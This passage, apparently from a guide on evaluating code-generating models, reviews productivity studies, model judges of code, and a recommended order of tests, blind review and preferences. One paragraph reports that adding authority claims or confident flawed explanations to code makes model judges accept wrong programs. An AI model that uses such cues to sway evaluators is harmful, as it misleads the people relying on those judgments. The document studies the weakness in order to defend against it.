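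Programmers may also prefer help that doesn't make them faster. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as possible. Some worked alone, while others had a model that completed their code or answered questions in a chat window. Those working alone took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Completions accepted |
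|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds | (chat only) |

Programmers accepted the fewest completions from CodeLlama 34B, although it seems to have saved them more time than CodeLlama 7B. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant. How often accepted completions were still in the program up to a minute later was a better indicator than how many were accepted. This happened more often with GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B than with CodeLlama 7B.

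Programmers generally worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but not in proportion to the scores. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval, yet its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. These models are now old and the tasks were short, so the figures are weak evidence about current tools. Showing that tuning makes programmers more productive still requires timing people at work, because acceptance rates and pass@1 are not substitutes for it.

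### Model judges of code

When tests are available, an evaluator can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with the test results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures whether a judge is too generous with a bias coefficient:

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i-O_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts program $i$, and $O_i$ is 1 if the program passes its tests. A positive $b$ means that the judge accepts more programs than pass the tests. But $b$ can be zero even when every verdict is wrong, for example if five of ten programs pass and the judge accepts only the other five. Sensitivity and specificity, used earlier to correct dialogue win rates, would reveal this problem because both would be zero.

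Early model judges were weak at predicting whether code passes tests. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with test results for programs written by Codex. ICE-Score, which prompts a language model to rate code, had rank correlations with correctness of 0.50 for Java, 0.49 for C++, 0.44 for JavaScript and 0.31 for Python. ROUGE-L did slightly better for Python, at 0.35. Recent judges can be much stronger, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on JudgeBench, but that benchmark involves picking the right answer from a pair, which is easier than deciding whether a single program works.

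Web applications are harder to judge because much of their quality appears only in use. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), experts compared 654 pairs of applications and could declare ties. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' labels on 70.3% of pairs, while a human evaluator agreed on 84.6%. GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 60.9% when it scored each application separately.

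The experts followed a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks written for each request. In a pilot without rubrics, two experts agreed on 65% of pairs when ties were counted and 91% when they were excluded. With rubrics, those figures were 92% and 95.5%. The rubrics therefore seem mainly to have settled when to call a tie. They may also have moved the labels further from users' tastes. Even without rubrics, experts matched the users' original votes only 53% of the time with ties counted.

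GPT-4.1 relied mostly on the code. It agreed with the experts on 69.6% of pairs when it saw only the code and 60.6% when it saw only a screenshot of the opening page. To find out what such a judge misses, Li and colleagues wrote 502 checks, each testing whether a page could perform a specific function, and used them to compare GPT-4.1 with UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates the page like a user.

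| Evaluator | Features it called working that did work | Working features it recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS had the same accuracy but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 often accepted a feature that didn't work because the relevant code was present. UI-TARS rejected working features when it failed to navigate the page. When GPT-4.1 scored applications separately with the rubric, combining the two raised its agreement with the experts only from 65.0% to 66.2%. The combination accepted an interactive feature if either evaluator did, so it couldn't remove GPT-4.1's false passes.

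Judges can also be too literal. One request called for star ratings in a category named "Demonstration", and the page had an equivalent row named "Presentation". People followed their instructions to accept equivalent features, but both the judge and the agent rejected the row.

Model judges usually agree with human votes more often when they can see what happened when the code ran. With logs or screenshots, GPT-4o's agreement with BigCodeArena votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 66.2%. But InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so evaluators have to check that the extra information helps the judge they choose. All these figures are lower than they would otherwise be because ties counted and each pair had only one user's vote.

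Superficial additions can also make a judge accept wrong code. In an example from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a judge correctly rejected a program, then accepted it when a claim of authority was added. All the judges tested were vulnerable to such changes in five programming languages, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested judges of code generation, code repair and test generation with misleading cues, including confident but flawed explanations. Accuracy rose sharply when a cue pointed to the right answer and fell sharply when it pointed to the wrong one, especially on hard problems.

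Models also make the opposite mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, which would lead them to find fault with correct programs. Making a judge stricter is not enough to correct both mistakes.

### A workable order of checks

Tests should come first because tidy code and confident comments don't affect their results. The evaluator runs both models' programs on the same held-out tests and automatically checks any stated constraints.

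Next, people review a random sample of each model's passing programs without knowing which model wrote them. They record functional faults separately from poor quality, because a program that doesn't work counts as a failure even if it is well written. For each functional fault they find, the evaluator adds a test and reruns every program from both models. Including some accepted human-written programs, as METR did, shows how often reviewers reject code that was good enough to use.

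A model judge can flag programs for closer attention, but it shouldn't approve them by itself. Before using one, the evaluator can give it programs that failed the tests, with and without confident comments, and count how often the comments change its verdict. Removing comments before asking about correctness is a simple precaution, though reviewers still need them to assess readability.

Suppose a starting model and a tuned model each write one program for each of 200 problems, and reviewers check every program that passes the tests. Evaluators should ask for preferences last, and only on problems where both programs are correct. For web pages and games, people should use the running programs before choosing between them.

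| After tests and review | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both programs correct | 90 |
| Only the tuned model's program correct | 15 |
| Only the starting model's program correct | 30 |
| Neither program correct | 65 |

Tuning lowered the share of problems solved from 60% to 52.5%, a loss of 7.5 ± 6.5 points. On the 90 problems that both models solved, people preferred the tuned model's program 54 times, a win rate of 60% ± 10 points. If voters had compared all 200 pairs without running the programs, and had liked the tuned model's style just as often on the wrong programs, its win rate would also have been 60%. Nobody would have noticed that it solved fewer problems.

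The 60% figure covers only the problems both models solved, which are probably the easier ones. It should be reported with the share of problems each model solved and the number of pairs compared. Averaging it with those shares into one score requires deciding how much weight to give style relative to correctness.

### When the tests are unreliable

The main objection to testing before review is that a false fail removes a good program before anyone reads it. Suppose 60% of a model's programs pass and reviewers accept 70% of those, so the measured acceptance rate is 42%. If reviewers would also accept 5% of the failing programs, the true rate is 44%, and testing first does little harm. If they would accept 30% of the failing programs, the true rate is 54%, and testing first excludes more than a fifth of the acceptable programs. It can also exclude more acceptable programs from one model than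 from the other, for instance if tuning changes how one of them names its functions.

Evaluators should always have people review a random sample of each model's programs that fail the tests. If the reviewers accept more than a few, evaluators should repair the tests before continuing the comparison. If repair is impractical, reviewers should judge a random sample of all the programs, whether or not they passed, and use the test results as evidence.

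Strict filtering also discards programs that are nearly right. Chi and colleagues point out that votes can give credit to slightly incorrect but useful code, and Ghoummaid and colleagues make a similar argument about snippets that an engineer could quickly fix. A programmer using a tool that suggests code may prefer a clear program with one obvious mistake to a correct but unreadable one, though a nearly correct program is still a failure in a system that runs code without supervision. Evaluators can directly measure how useful each model's output is to programmers by timing how long they take to get it working.

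For many interfaces, tests can't cover everything users care about. They can confirm that a page loads and that a button saves a form, but not that the layout makes sense. The tests should therefore cover only those basic functions. People should then try every version that runs and use a rubric to record which requested features work before they say which version they prefer.
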